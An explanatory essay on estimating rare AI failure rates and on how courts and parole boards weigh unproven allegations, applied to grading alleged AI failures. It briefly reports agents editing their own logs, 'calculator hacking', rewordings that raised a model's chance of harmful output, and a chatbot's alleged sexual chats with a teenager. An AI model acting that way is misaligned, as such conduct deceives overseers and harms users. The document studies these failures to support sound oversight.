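A factor of 10 is a large error for a committee choosing between limits on use, but the forecasts are far more informative than a test that found nothing. The percentages also cover a narrow set of cases. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers and looked for a telltale keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, while real users change what they ask. The researchers did not study any deployment more than about 1,000 times larger than its test.

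Jones and colleagues used the one-sentence shortcut because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers much more often, sampled from this altered version, and weighted the answers to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

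Their results also show how misleading single answers can be. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took one standard answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them in 10,000 attempts. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised that chance to 19%. The method needs access to the model's internal weights, so an outside regulator usually could not use it. It also depends on an AI judge to recognise harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues tested only small models on single questions.

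*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar correction but changes the questions instead of the model, concentrating on inputs that make the model fail. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without waiting for one to turn up by chance. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, then extreme answers have a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessively long answers. But they generate the prompts artificially,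 and they warn that the probabilities do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The most direct way to forecast how a model will behave in real use is to have it continue past conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations, having each new model write the next reply before its release. Their forecasts of how common each kind of misbehaviour would be were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though they were more useful where a rate had changed a lot. The researchers also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

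Replaying is harder for a coding agent, because what it does next depends on files, tools and network connections. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate these for about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own staff. When a third model tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but a simulation can look real to a model and still differ in a way that affects how often the agent fails.

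### Allowing for prior beliefs and uncertain recall

A committee usually knows something about a system before it sees test results, and it is rarely sure of the recall. A Bayesian calculation takes both into account. The committee lists the possible combinations of failure rate and recall and gives each one a starting probability, called a prior. It then multiplies each prior by the probability that the combination would have produced the observed result, and rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

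With the coding agent's 12 failures and 28 of 40 planted cases found, the Jeffreys prior, a standard weak prior, gives a middle estimate of about 18 failures per million runs and a 95% range of 9 to 31. The simpler calculation gave almost the same answer because there is enough evidence to outweigh the starting assumptions.

The calculation matters much more for the new version with 30,000 clean runs. Suppose the committee considers two possible failure rates for it, the old version's rate of 17 per million runs and the rule of three's limit of 200 per million. The committee also thinks the search's recall is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

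At the high rate, 30,000 runs contain six failures on average. The search would miss all of them 30% of the time at a recall of 0.2, 5% of the time at 0.5, and under 1% of the time at 0.8, which averages 12%. At the low rate, the average chance of a clean result is 78%. If the committee began by thinking the two rates equally likely, the probability of the high rate is now 12/(12 + 78), or 13%. The table compares this with a calculation that fixes recall at 0.5:

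| Probability of the high rate before the test | After a clean test, recall known to be 0.5 | After a clean test, recall 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 13% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Average recall is 0.5 in both columns, but uncertainty about recall more than doubles the remaining risk. If the true rate is the high one, the clean result most likely happened because recall was only 0.2. Using only the average recall leaves out this possibility.

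The prior matters at least as much, and committee members may disagree about it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* provides a template in which developers publish the ratio of the clean result's probability at the low rate to its probability at the high rate. Each member can then apply this ratio to their own starting odds. For the new version, the ratio is about 16 if recall is 0.5, but only between six and seven if recall is uncertain.

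All of these rates refer to a particular pattern of use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure, given a stated mix of tasks. At 17 failures per million, the coding agent has about an 18% chance of completing its next 100,000 runs without a failure. If customers begin giving it riskier tasks, that figure no longer applies.

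### When the estimates fail

Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones because the engineers who write them already know what a failure looks like. If the search finds 70% of the planted cases but only 35% of the real ones, the company would estimate from the coding agent's 12 established failures that there are about 17 in total, when there are about 34. Planting more cases of the same type would only make the company more confident in the wrong estimate. Planting copies of failures that were discovered by accident, such as those customers reported, would work better because nobody chose them for being easy to find.

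A new model also makes the estimates unreliable. The coding agent's count applies to the version that made the logged runs, and the company may change the model, its instructions or its tools several times a year. The old rate can serve as a prior for the next version, but not as a measurement. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next, so a count can go out of date even without a new version. They add that their results do not cover sudden changes in what a model can do.

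Every method also depends on the failures leaving some trace in the logs. If the company failed to log 10% of the agent's runs, it could raise the estimate from 17 to 19, but only if the unlogged runs were no different from the others. Software that stops recording when it crashes would break that assumption, and so would an agent that edits its own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. No formula can correct for this, so the company needs outside evidence, such as customers' own records. Without such evidence, it may be better to give no estimate, as Mengesha and colleagues do when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or when experts cannot agree on one.

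Severity is the condition most likely to mislead a committee, because a search can be good at finding minor failures and poor at finding severe ones. Suppose three of the coding agent's 12 failures were severe and the rest were minor. Dividing three by the overall recall of 0.70 gives an estimate of about four severe failures in total. But the 40 planted cases might have included 27 minor ones, of which the search found 24, and 13 severe ones, of which it found four. Recall is then 0.89 for minor failures and 0.31 for severe ones, and dividing three by 0.31 gives about 10 severe failures. With only 13 severe cases planted, the total could be from five to 24. If the release decision depends on severe failures, most of the planted cases should be severe.

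## How courts and parole boards treat conduct never charged or proved

An estimate of how many failures a search missed does not establish whether a particular accusation is true. Courts and parole boards routinely deal with unproven accusations. Prosecutors drop cases because a witness will not testify, juries acquit people who may well have done what they were accused of, and some complaints arrive decades late. Whoever makes the next decision about the accused person must still decide how to treat the accusation.

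Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but civil courts usually apply the balance of probabilities, so a person can be acquitted and then lose a civil claim over the same events. If an allegation falls short of even the civil standard, some decision-makers must treat it as false and others may give it weight, depending on what the decision is for.

### Taking a child into care

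Under section 31(2) of the Children Act 1989, a council in England and Wales that wants a care order must satisfy a court that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Only then may the court consider whether a care order would be best for the child.

*R (on the application of Pearce and another) v Parole Board* (Hodge and Hughes, 2023), a UK Supreme Court judgment about parole, traces how judges have read this threshold. In Re H (1996), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that "likely" means only a real possibility, so a court can act on a risk well below 50%. But the past events behind the prediction must be more likely than not to have happened. Suppose a council argues that a baby is at risk because her father injured an older child. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that he did, the judge must decide the case as if he had not.

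Lord Hoffmann wrote in Re B (2008) that when a legal rule requires proof of a fact, the law operates "a binary system in which the only values are zero and one". A judge cannot find that an event might have happened. If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof has failed, and the court treats the event as not having happened.

Lord Hoffmann saw "no conceptual reason" why a prediction could not rest on unproven facts, and he accepted that this might be prudent in some cases, such as air raid warnings, where people take shelter before anyone has proved that an attack is coming. The House of Lords required predictions of harm in care cases to rest on proved facts because it did not want the state to break up families on suspicion. Lady Hale, who helped to frame the Children Act 1989, wrote in Re B that the threshold for a care order would provide no protection if unsubstantiated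 suspicions could cross it.

The wording of the Act supports this. A council must investigate when it has reasonable cause to suspect harm, and a court can make an emergency or interim order on reasonable grounds for believing that a child is at risk. To make a full care order, the court must be "satisfied". Suspicion therefore has legal effects, but only short-term ones.

Even in care cases, judges sometimes weigh an unproven possibility. Suppose a court finds that either the mother or the father shook a baby but cannot tell which. The parents then separate, and the baby stays with the mother. In Re O, Lord Nicholls thought it would be "grotesque" to proceed as though neither parent posed a risk, so the court may consider the possibility that the mother did it. If the court cannot establish that anyone harmed the child, it must disregard the allegation.

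### Deciding whether a prisoner is safe to release

The Parole Board for England and Wales considers around 25,000 cases a year. For many of the most serious offenders, its panels ask whether the prisoner must still be confined to protect the public. The Board did not consider accusations that had not led to a conviction until 2018, when the case of John Worboys, a London taxi driver, ended that practice.

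In 2009 a court convicted Worboys of 19 serious sexual offences against 12 victims. He received an indeterminate sentence for public protection, which has a minimum term but no fixed end. In December 2017 a parole panel directed his release without considering any of the allegations made by about 80 other women. These women had described an unusual and strikingly similar method, apparently in many cases independently.

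In *R (DSD and NBV) v Parole Board* (2018), two women challenged the Parole Board's decision to release John Worboys, and three High Court judges quashed it. They held that the panel should have inquired further into the circumstances of his offending, because his limited account of it might undermine his credibility. They stressed that they had not found him too dangerous to release, because a new panel would decide that.

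The allegations mattered partly as a test of his honesty. According to the women's lawyers, Worboys claimed that the trigger for his offending arose in 2005 or 2006. If he had attacked anyone before then, he was misleading the psychologists and the panel. LBC's *Sexual assault victims being failed by police warns Carrie Johnson* (2026) reports that publicity about the case led more victims to come forward. He admitted further crimes committed between 2000 and 2008. A judge gave him two life sentences in 2019, and the Board refused him parole in May 2026. His case is a strong argument for considering unproven allegations, but it doesn't show much about how often they are true, because few prisoners face 80 similar ones.

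### Pearce and the allegations nobody had tested

The Worboys judgment left open whether a panel could give weight to an allegation without first finding that it was true. In March 2019 the Board issued guidance that allowed panels to disregard an allegation, make a finding of fact, or assess the allegation and decide "whether and how to take it into account". Dean Pearce, a prisoner, argued that the third option was unlawful.

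Pearce sexually assaulted two women in 2009, both strangers walking home alone late at night. He too received an indeterminate sentence, and his minimum term ended in November 2013. When a panel reviewed his case in May 2019, it had a record of eight other incidents between 1994 and 2004. A jury had acquitted him of one, and the others had not led to a prosecution. Some involved accusations of rape, and in others he himself had told the police about an encounter with a woman.

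The panel asked him about six of the eight incidents. He said he had often been arrested when young and mostly could not remember the details, which the panel did not believe. In one case from 2002, a 12-year-old girl had denied any sexual contact with him, but DNA matching his was on her clothing, and the panel found as a fact that contact had occurred. In another, he now denied any sexual activity, though he had told police at the time that it was consensual. The panel called four more of the incidents "of concern" and noted that several began with him befriending a lone woman late at night. It refused to release him but recommended a move to an open prison, where staff could test the risk he posed.

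The Court of Appeal upheld that decision but declared parts of the guidance unlawful. Lady Justice Macur held that a panel must first find facts on the balance of probabilities and then assess risk from those facts alone. In her view, weighing an allegation by its seriousness whenever some evidence supported it would lead to "no smoke without fire" reasoning.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected two compulsory stages

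The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2023. Pearce's lawyers had relied on Lord Hoffmann to argue that a panel must ignore an allegation without a finding because it is a "non-fact". Hodge and Hughes replied that his rule of zero or one covers only "facts in issue", the facts a party must prove to establish a claim or defence. Judges have never had to apply it to every piece of information that bears on such a fact.

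In a shipping dispute, a company refused to honour a guarantee because, it said, somebody had paid a bribe to obtain the underlying contract. Its only evidence was a set of confessions to Chinese police, and the other side said the police had used torture. The trial judge could not rule torture out, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that he could treat it as a real possibility when deciding how far to trust the confessions. The bribe was the fact in issue, and the possible torture affected only the weight of the evidence for it.

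The rule of zero or one fits predictions of danger even less well. In a case about deporting a man on national security grounds, Lord Hoffmann himself had written that a standard of proof is "not particularly helpful" for judging the extent of future risk. The judge has to look at everything together, including how serious the harm would be and what deportation would do to the man. Magistrates do something similar when the police bring back a person suspected of breaking bail conditions. They weigh each piece of material, from bare assertion to documentary proof, by its quality.

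The comparison with care orders failed because a child stays at home if the council cannot cross the threshold, whereas a prisoner who cannot meet the test for release stays in prison under a sentence that a court has already imposed. The judges thought that if there was a real possibility that he would seriously harm somebody, the Board could not be satisfied that confinement was unnecessary. The Parole Board's statute also lacks the Children Act's graduated requirements of suspicion and proof.

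Macur had asked how it could be fair to count an unproven allegation. Hodge and Hughes answered that fairness governs the procedure, so the prisoner must be able to respond and to argue that the panel should ignore the allegation, but that fairness does not limit the panel to proven facts.

The ruling still requires panels to look for facts first. No5's *Supreme Court judgment handed down in R (Pearce) v Parole Board* (2023), from the barristers' chambers that represented Pearce, emphasises this order. A panel should try to establish whether the allegation is true. If it cannot, it should try to establish the surrounding circumstances, which may show risk by themselves. It may give weight to a "serious possibility" that the allegation is true only after taking these steps, and must do so with considerable caution. A prisoner can challenge a decision if the panel could reasonably have made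 findings but did not, or if it relied irrationally on flimsy allegations.

Two earlier cases show when a parole panel may take unproven allegations into account. In one, the panel knew that the prisoner's former partner had accused him of assault and later withdrawn her statement. He admitted a heated argument at her home, and there were police reports. The High Court held that the panel could consider the accusation alongside those facts and established concerns about his relationships with women. In the other, a panel declined to make any findings about alleged domestic violence, but decided that the complaints may well have been true and concluded that the man was a risk. The High Court overturned that decision. In the Supreme Court's reading, the panel erred by making no findings when it could have made some.

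The Supreme Court held that the guidance was lawful but invited the Board to review it. The court wanted clearer emphasis on finding facts where possible and on the prisoner's chance to respond. It also disliked the guidance's category of a "mere allegation" with no factual basis, because sorting allegations into two groups distracts a panel from the quality of the evidence.

### What panels do now

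The Board rewrote its instructions in September 2023, and its website still carried that version in January 2026. The Parole Board's *Guidance on Allegations* (2023) sets out a sequence:

1. Ask whether the allegation could affect the assessment of risk if it were true. If not, ignore it.
2. Ask whether the decision needs it. If recent convictions for assault already rule out release, there is little purpose in investigating one more alleged assault.
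3. Investigate, and make findings on the balance of probabilities wherever the information is sufficient and the prisoner has had a chance to challenge it.
4. If no finding is possible, invite both sides to comment and ask whether there is a serious possibility that the allegation is true.
5. Decide how much weight it deserves, considering both its likelihood and its seriousness, and explain this in the written reasons.

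Panels often make progress at the third step by splitting an allegation into parts. If a prisoner is accused of punching a man in a pub and the evidence of the punch is poor, the panel may still be able to find that the prisoner was there, was drunk and had been aggressive. Those findings may be enough to decide the case if the prisoner's violence has always followed drinking.

The fourth step matters most when the evidence exists but the panel cannot see or test it. In the guidance's example, police have arrested a prisoner on suspicion of murdering his partner. The police will not share their evidence during the investigation, and his lawyer has told him not to answer questions. The panel may still take the allegation into account, because it is so severe and relevant and at least some of the underlying facts are proven.

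A parole panel may examine the events behind a charge even if the prisoner was acquitted. It may find that he hit somebody, but only a criminal court can find him guilty of assault.

The guidance also lists allegations that will probably deserve no weight. One is an anonymous written accusation with no details. Another is a police interview that took place only because the person had a conviction for a similar offence. A third is a victim's claim, with no other evidence, that the prisoner made a series of silent phone calls from an untraceable number.

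Under the written test, a panel must disregard an allegation if it finds it more likely than not that the event did not happen. Read literally, this would rule out every allegation with a probability below 50% and leave almost nothing for the fourth step to cover. The instructions make sense only if "no finding" means that the panel has too little evidence to decide. A panel that has heard both sides fully and thinks the allegation 40% likely should find that the event did not happen. A panel that reaches 40% because the only witness will not speak can make no finding, so it may still give the allegation some weight.

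### Choosing a sentence

Unlike parole panels, sentencing judges impose punishment. Federal judges in the United States calculate a recommended sentencing range using guidelines from the US Sentencing Commission, and Guideline 1B1.3 requires them to include "relevant conduct". This covers what defendants did while preparing for the crime, committing it or trying to avoid detection. For offences such as drug dealing, where the range depends on quantity, it also covers other acts in the same course of conduct. A man convicted of selling 10 grams can receive a sentence based on a kilogram if the judge finds it more likely than not that he sold the rest, even if prosecutors never charged him with those sales.

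In United States v. Watts (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to consider conduct at sentencing even if a jury had acquitted the defendant of it. Police had found cocaine and loaded guns in Watts's home. The jury convicted him of a drug offence but acquitted him of using a gun in connection with it, and the judge still increased his sentencing range because of the guns. The Court reasoned that an acquittal shows only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, and a judge can share that doubt and still think the allegation is more likely true than not.

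The reasoning is sound as a matter of probability, but it is hard to explain to a defendant who has just won on that charge. The Commission changed the guideline in 2024, and since 1 November of that year relevant conduct has excluded conduct of which a federal court acquitted the defendant, unless the same conduct also helps to establish the crime of conviction. Watts still stands as a ruling on the Constitution, and uncharged conduct still counts. This is a little odd, because a prosecutor who brings a weak charge and loses is now worse off at sentencing than one who never brought it. The Commission can amend its guidelines every year, so the current text is worth checking before relying on this rule.

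American sentencing requires more proof of uncharged conduct than English parole does. A judge who thinks an uncharged drug sale is 40% likely cannot add it to the quantity used for sentencing, but an English parole panel might give weight to a similar allegation. The difference makes sense if sentencing punishes particular acts and parole decisions predict future ones.

### Letting a jury hear about other acts

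A jury in an American federal criminal trial must decide whether the defendant committed the crime charged, but evidence of other wrongs might lead it to convict him for being a bad person. Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars such evidence when its purpose is to show that he has a bad character and acted in keeping with it. The rule allows the evidence for other purposes, such as showing motive, intent, knowledge or identity.

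Huddleston v. United States (1988) settled how sure the judge must be that the other act happened. Huddleston was accused of selling stolen videotapes, and the dispute was whether he knew they were stolen. To show that he knew, prosecutors told the jury he had earlier sold suspiciously cheap televisions from the same supplier. He argued that the judge should first have found it more likely than not that the televisions were stolen too.

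The Supreme Court disagreed. The judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find that the earlier act more likely than not happened, and the jury then decides for itself. The Court relied on other protections to prevent unfairness. The evidence must be relevant and offered for a proper purpose, the judge can exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and on request the judge must tell the jury what it may use the evidence for. The Court also observed that pieces of evidence that prove little separately may prove a point together.

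### Three allegations, each 40% likely

To see the effect of combining weak evidence, suppose that three people each accuse a prisoner of a different assault, and that a panel thinks each accusation is 40% likely to be true.

The rule of zero or one doesn't count unproved allegations, so the panel would assess the prisoner as if he had committed only the offences he was convicted of. A commentary on Pearce (nzcriminallaw, 2023) points out that an unproved allegation may have been nearly proved. The rule treats an allegation that is 49% likely to be true the same as one that is 1% likely.

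Counting accusations is misleading until somebody has checked where each one came from. If the three accusations are independent and each has a 40% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 78%. If all three come from one witness, whose story is either true throughout or false throughout, the chance stays at 40%. If two come from such a witness and the third from an independent witness, it is 64%.

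The rule also makes the opposite mistake. If three independent accusations were each 60% likely to be true, the rule would treat all three as certain, although the chance that all three are true is only 22%.

A past assault matters to a parole panel because of what it suggests about the future. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a prisoner who committed at least one of the alleged assaults has a 30% chance of committing another, while one who committed none has a 5% chance. The three views of the evidence then lead to very different forecasts:

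| How the panel treats the allegations | Chance that at least one is true | Risk of a further assault |
|---|---|---|
| Counts none of them | Treated as 0% | 5% |
| All rest on one witness | 40% | 15% |
| Independent of one another | 78% | 25% |

Similar accusations can be stronger evidence together because they support one another. Hodge and Hughes wrote that a panel facing several similar allegations from independent sources might conclude that a prisoner had followed a dangerous course of conduct, even if it could not find any single allegation true. They thought it improbable that all the allegations would be false, and the similarities may corroborate each incident.

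How much several accusations support one another depends on why each is 40% likely to be true. Suppose that, before any accusation, there was a 10% chance that the prisoner attacked women in a particular way. One accusation would raise this to 40% if it were six times as likely to be made if he did as if he did not. Three such accusations, each made without knowledge of the others, would raise it to 96%.

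But suppose his convictions had already led the panel to start at 25%. An accusation only twice as likely to arise if he is guilty as if he is innocent would also bring it to 40%, and three of those would bring it to only 73%. Both panels would have rated any one accusation at 40%, but the second would have relied more on his convictions. If it forgot this when combining its three ratings, it would count those convictions three times.

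The figures of 96% and 73% also depend on the accusations being independent. Publicity can prompt false or mistaken accusations as well as true ones, witnesses can talk to each other, and police may question a man only because of his record. Independence needs separate evidence, such as statements made before the publicity or details that the newspapers never printed.

### The objection from fairness

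Macur's worry about smoke and fire is serious. People with criminal records attract accusations, as the Supreme Court acknowledged, and a prisoner may find it almost impossible to disprove alleged conduct from fifteen years ago. It is hard to tell an innocent man who cannot remember the day from a guilty man who pretends not to. If unproven accusations count, anyone with a grudge can also affect a prisoner's chance of release by making one.

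In the 2018 Worboys case, the Parole Board opposed the use of unproven allegations. Its lawyer argued that a panel could not use them merely as background, because they are relevant only to the extent that they make it more likely that the prisoner committed other offences. He also doubted that any practical procedure would let the prisoner test the evidence properly.

One argument for weighing unproven allegations is that if a panel gives an allegation no weight, it acts as if the allegation were certainly false, and other people bear the risk if it is true. The allegations that are hardest to prove are also not always the weakest. The Parole Board cannot compel witnesses to attend, and a judge who chaired one of its panels said those who stay away include children and people who are afraid of the prisoner. Under the Court of Appeal's rule, a prisoner who frightened his accusers into silence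 could have had a better record than one who did not.

Hodge and Hughes added that the Board does not convict or punish anyone. This is true in law but less persuasive for people like Pearce, who was five and a half years past his minimum term when the panel refused to release him. To a prisoner on an indeterminate sentence, a refusal feels much like a longer sentence. The judges partly addressed this by requiring panels to consider the hardship of keeping a man who is not dangerous in prison.

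The case for counting unproven allegations is strongest when a mistake in the accused's favour could cause grave harm to others and the accused has a real chance to answer. It is weakest when the decision inflicts a severe loss that the state has to justify, such as when a court takes away someone's child.

Procedural safeguards make the approach more defensible. The person must know what the allegation is and where it came from, unless disclosure would be unsafe, and must have a real opportunity to answer it, in writing or in person. A dispute about important facts will often call for an oral hearing, but the Board has sometimes been reluctant to hold one. Solicitors Journal's *Hanson v Parole Board* reports that in one year the Board made 734 final decisions on whether to end the supervision of people released from indeterminate sentences, and directed only four oral hearings. In July 2026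 the High Court held that the Board's guidance on those hearings was unlawful.

Panels must also give reasons. The Parole Board's *Top Ten Decision Writing Tips* advises members to check that they have applied Pearce to new allegations and explained how, because failing to do so often leads to successful challenges. It also advises against words such as "probably" and "potentially" when summarising the evidence. That is sensible advice against vagueness, but a panel that relies on a serious possibility has to say how likely it thinks the allegation is. The document also refers to a "codified public protection test", so panels may now apply different statutory wording from that interpreted by the Supreme Court in 2023.

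The remaining safeguard is to give no weight to bare assertion. If a report says only that somebody once accused the prisoner, without a source or any circumstances, the panel cannot assess it and the prisoner cannot answer it. Hodge and Hughes thought that such cases would be rare, since there is often a police report or a statement from the complainant. They also endorsed Macur's example of a man with convictions for assaulting children, whom police arrest after an attack in a playground but never charge. If police arrested him only because of his record, the panel should give the arrest no weight. If they arrested him because people often saw him at that playground, the panel can ask him why he was there.

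## Judging an AI failure that has been alleged but not established

The people who decide whether to release an AI system often have accusations against it that nobody has tested, much as a parole panel may have about a prisoner. Suppose the pharmacy chain's safety committee is reviewing its prescription agent. It has five allegations, and its members agree on a rough likelihood that each is true:

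- **0.8:** A man received twice his prescribed dose. He kept the packet, and the sales record shows that the agent renewed the prescription, but the software has deleted the agent's log.
- **0.5:** A customer's address went to a stranger. The agent and a clerk had both worked on the file that morning.
- **0.3:** A woman claims that the agent told her she could safely combine two drugs. The software supplier has a recording but has not sent it yet.
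- **0.3:** A man received somebody else's tablets, but the packing slip carries a clerk's initials.
- **0.1:** An anonymous post claims that the agent renews prescriptions for dead patients. It names no shop, date or patient.

How bad this record looks depends on the rule the committee follows.

### Three rules

Under a proof rule, the committee counts only established failures. If its standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, it counts only the double dose, because the alleged address leak has a likelihood of 0.5 and so is not more likely true than false. English judges decide care cases this way, following Re B.

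The best argument for the proof rule is that anyone can make an accusation, including a competitor, and a developer cannot plan around rumours. The rule also leads to few mistakes. By the committee's estimates, treating the double dose as true and the other four allegations as false produces 1.4 mistakes on average, and no other way of sorting the five does better. But 1.2 of those 1.4 mistakes are real failures that the committee ignores. The rule therefore makes most sense when ignoring a real failure is no worse than blaming the system for a false one.

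Under a weighting rule, the committee adds up the likelihoods of the five allegations, which gives an expected total of 2.0 failures. The rule uses everything the committee knows, and its total is right on average even if some allegations are connected. The chance that at least one allegation is true is 96% if the five are independent, but could be as low as 80% if they are connected. In Pearce, the UK Supreme Court allowed parole panels to use a looser form of weighting after they have tried to find the facts.

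The weakness of the weighting rule is that the likelihoods are guesses. If the committee gave each of a hundred anonymous posts a likelihood of 0.1, it would add the equivalent of ten failures to the record. If only one of those posts were true, the committee would have overcounted by nine.

Under a rebuttal rule, the committee treats every credible allegation as true until the developer, or whoever runs the system, disproves it. It starts with five failures, or four if it decides that the anonymous post is not credible. The rule gives the people who hold the evidence a reason to produce it. If the chain and its supplier could disprove every false allegation, the count would fall to the true number, which the committee estimates at 2.0 on average. If the logs are gone and nobody can disprove anything, the count stays at five, even though about three of the allegations are probably false.

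People can follow the rebuttal rule without meaning to. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that contributors to the AI Incident Database may document a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred. That standard is sensible for a catalogue, but anyone who counts every entry as a failure is treating every allegation as true. Developers also seldom answer. Since editors began tagging official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

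| Allegation | Proof rule | Weighting rule | Rebuttal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Leaked address | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drug advice | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wrong tablets | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dead patients | 0 | 0.1 | 1 if credible |
| Total | 1 | 2.0 | 4 or 5 |

The committee can use different rules for different purposes. The weighting rule is best for estimating risk, and the proof rule is fairer for anything the committee publishes about a developer. The rebuttal rule is defensible when the developer holds evidence that could settle the matter and refuses to produce it.

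### What carries over from the courts

Judges require proof before they take away someone's child or freedom. An AI system has neither to lose, and the law does not presume it innocent, so the strongest legal reason for ignoring unproven allegations does not apply to it.

When an AI system is accused of a failure, its developer has revenue and a reputation at stake, and its users may depend on it. In October 2025 Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Even lawyers for families suing the company worried about the effect on young users who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked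 to teen suicide* (2026), argues against holding AI companies liable without proof of fault. Because the harm is visible and the benefits often are not, he says, courts could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is also a good objection to the rebuttal rule, because patients whom the agent has spared a dangerous error will not write to the committee to defend it.

Unlike a prisoner asked about events from years ago, a developer often has the logs, so it is fairer to expect an answer.

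The American rule against using past acts to show bad character applies poorly to AI models, because copies of the same model with the same instructions and tools tend to fail in the same ways. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database proposed the term "variants" for incidents with the same cause, similar harms and the same system. But a new version may behave quite differently even if the product keeps its name. Suppose an allegation about the old version is 80% likely to be true and, if it is, there is a 50% chance that an update has since removed the fault. The chance that the current version has the fault is then 40%.

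### A scale for grading allegations

Drug regulators have graded unproven allegations for decades, because most reports of side effects are only suspicions. The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, sorts reports into six categories. To choose one, an assessor asks whether the timing fits, whether an illness or another drug could explain the event, what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug, and sometimes what happened when they took it again.

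Each of these questions has an equivalent for AI. A committee can ask whether the system was running at the time, whether a person or other software could have caused the failure, and whether the problem stopped when somebody switched the system off. Giving a patient a suspect drug again is rarely ethical, but engineers can often rerun a model safely in a closed environment.

The scale below adapts the six categories to AI failures, using four kinds of evidence: logs, attribution to a particular model and version, reproduction, and an independent witness. An independent witness is someone who saw the event or its traces and does not rely on the accuser's or the developer's account.

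| Grade | Evidence needed | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Reliable logs show the act and identify the model and version, and no other explanation fits. If the logs leave doubt, somebody has reproduced the failure or an independent witness supports it. | None yet |
| Probable | The evidence ties the act to the system and another cause is unlikely. Partial logs, a reproduction or an independent witness supports the allegation. | Double dose |
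| Possible | The system was in use at the time, but another cause is about equally likely or key information is missing. | Leaked address |
| Unlikely | The timing does not fit, or another cause is more likely. | Wrong tablets |
| Awaiting evidence | Somebody is obtaining evidence that could change the grade. | Drug advice |
| Cannot be judged | The report is too vague or contradictory, and nobody can add to it. | Dead patients |

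WHO-UMC advises assessors to start with "possible" or "probable", the most common categories, and then check whether the next one up or down fits better. In the AI version, Confirmed and Probable both meet the balance-of-probabilities standard. A Possible failure might still have to be reported under the EU's "reasonable likelihood" test, but reporting it would not make it established.

The allegations about the drug advice and the wrong tablets both have a likelihood of 0.3, but they get different grades. The committee doubts the drug advice allegation because it has not heard the recording, and the tablets allegation because the packing slip suggests a clerk was responsible. A single email could settle the drug advice allegation, so the committee should follow it up before voting.

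If engineers can't reproduce an alleged failure, that is only weak evidence against the allegation, because a rare failure will seldom show up in a few reruns. They also need the version and settings in use at the time of the alleged failure. If the developer has retired that version, reproduction may be impossible.

WHO-UMC warns that no grading system has been shown to measure precisely how likely a drug is to have caused an event. Grading can reduce disagreement between assessors, but it cannot prove a connection. The five likelihoods are also judgements, and the committee should record the evidence beside each one.

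### Lawsuits that end without a finding

In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought the first of several lawsuits against Character.AI and Google, which had hired the app's founders and licensed some of its technology. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought other cases. In January 2026 both companies agreed in principle to settle. According to Nolan, they did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

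Different parts of Garcia's allegation deserve different grades. Nolan and JURIST both report as fact that Setzer had sexualised conversations with the chatbot, which Character.AI hosted. That claim is Probable, and the chat logs could confirm it. The logs could also show whether the chatbot encouraged suicide, which both articles report only as an allegation. That claim is Awaiting evidence if the committee can get the logs and Possible if it cannot. The claim that the chatbot caused his death is Possible at most, because Setzer had been struggling with his mental health and no log can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

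A committee can count a failure without first settling the cause of a death. A chatbot that has a sexual conversation with a 14-year-old has failed, whatever happens afterwards.

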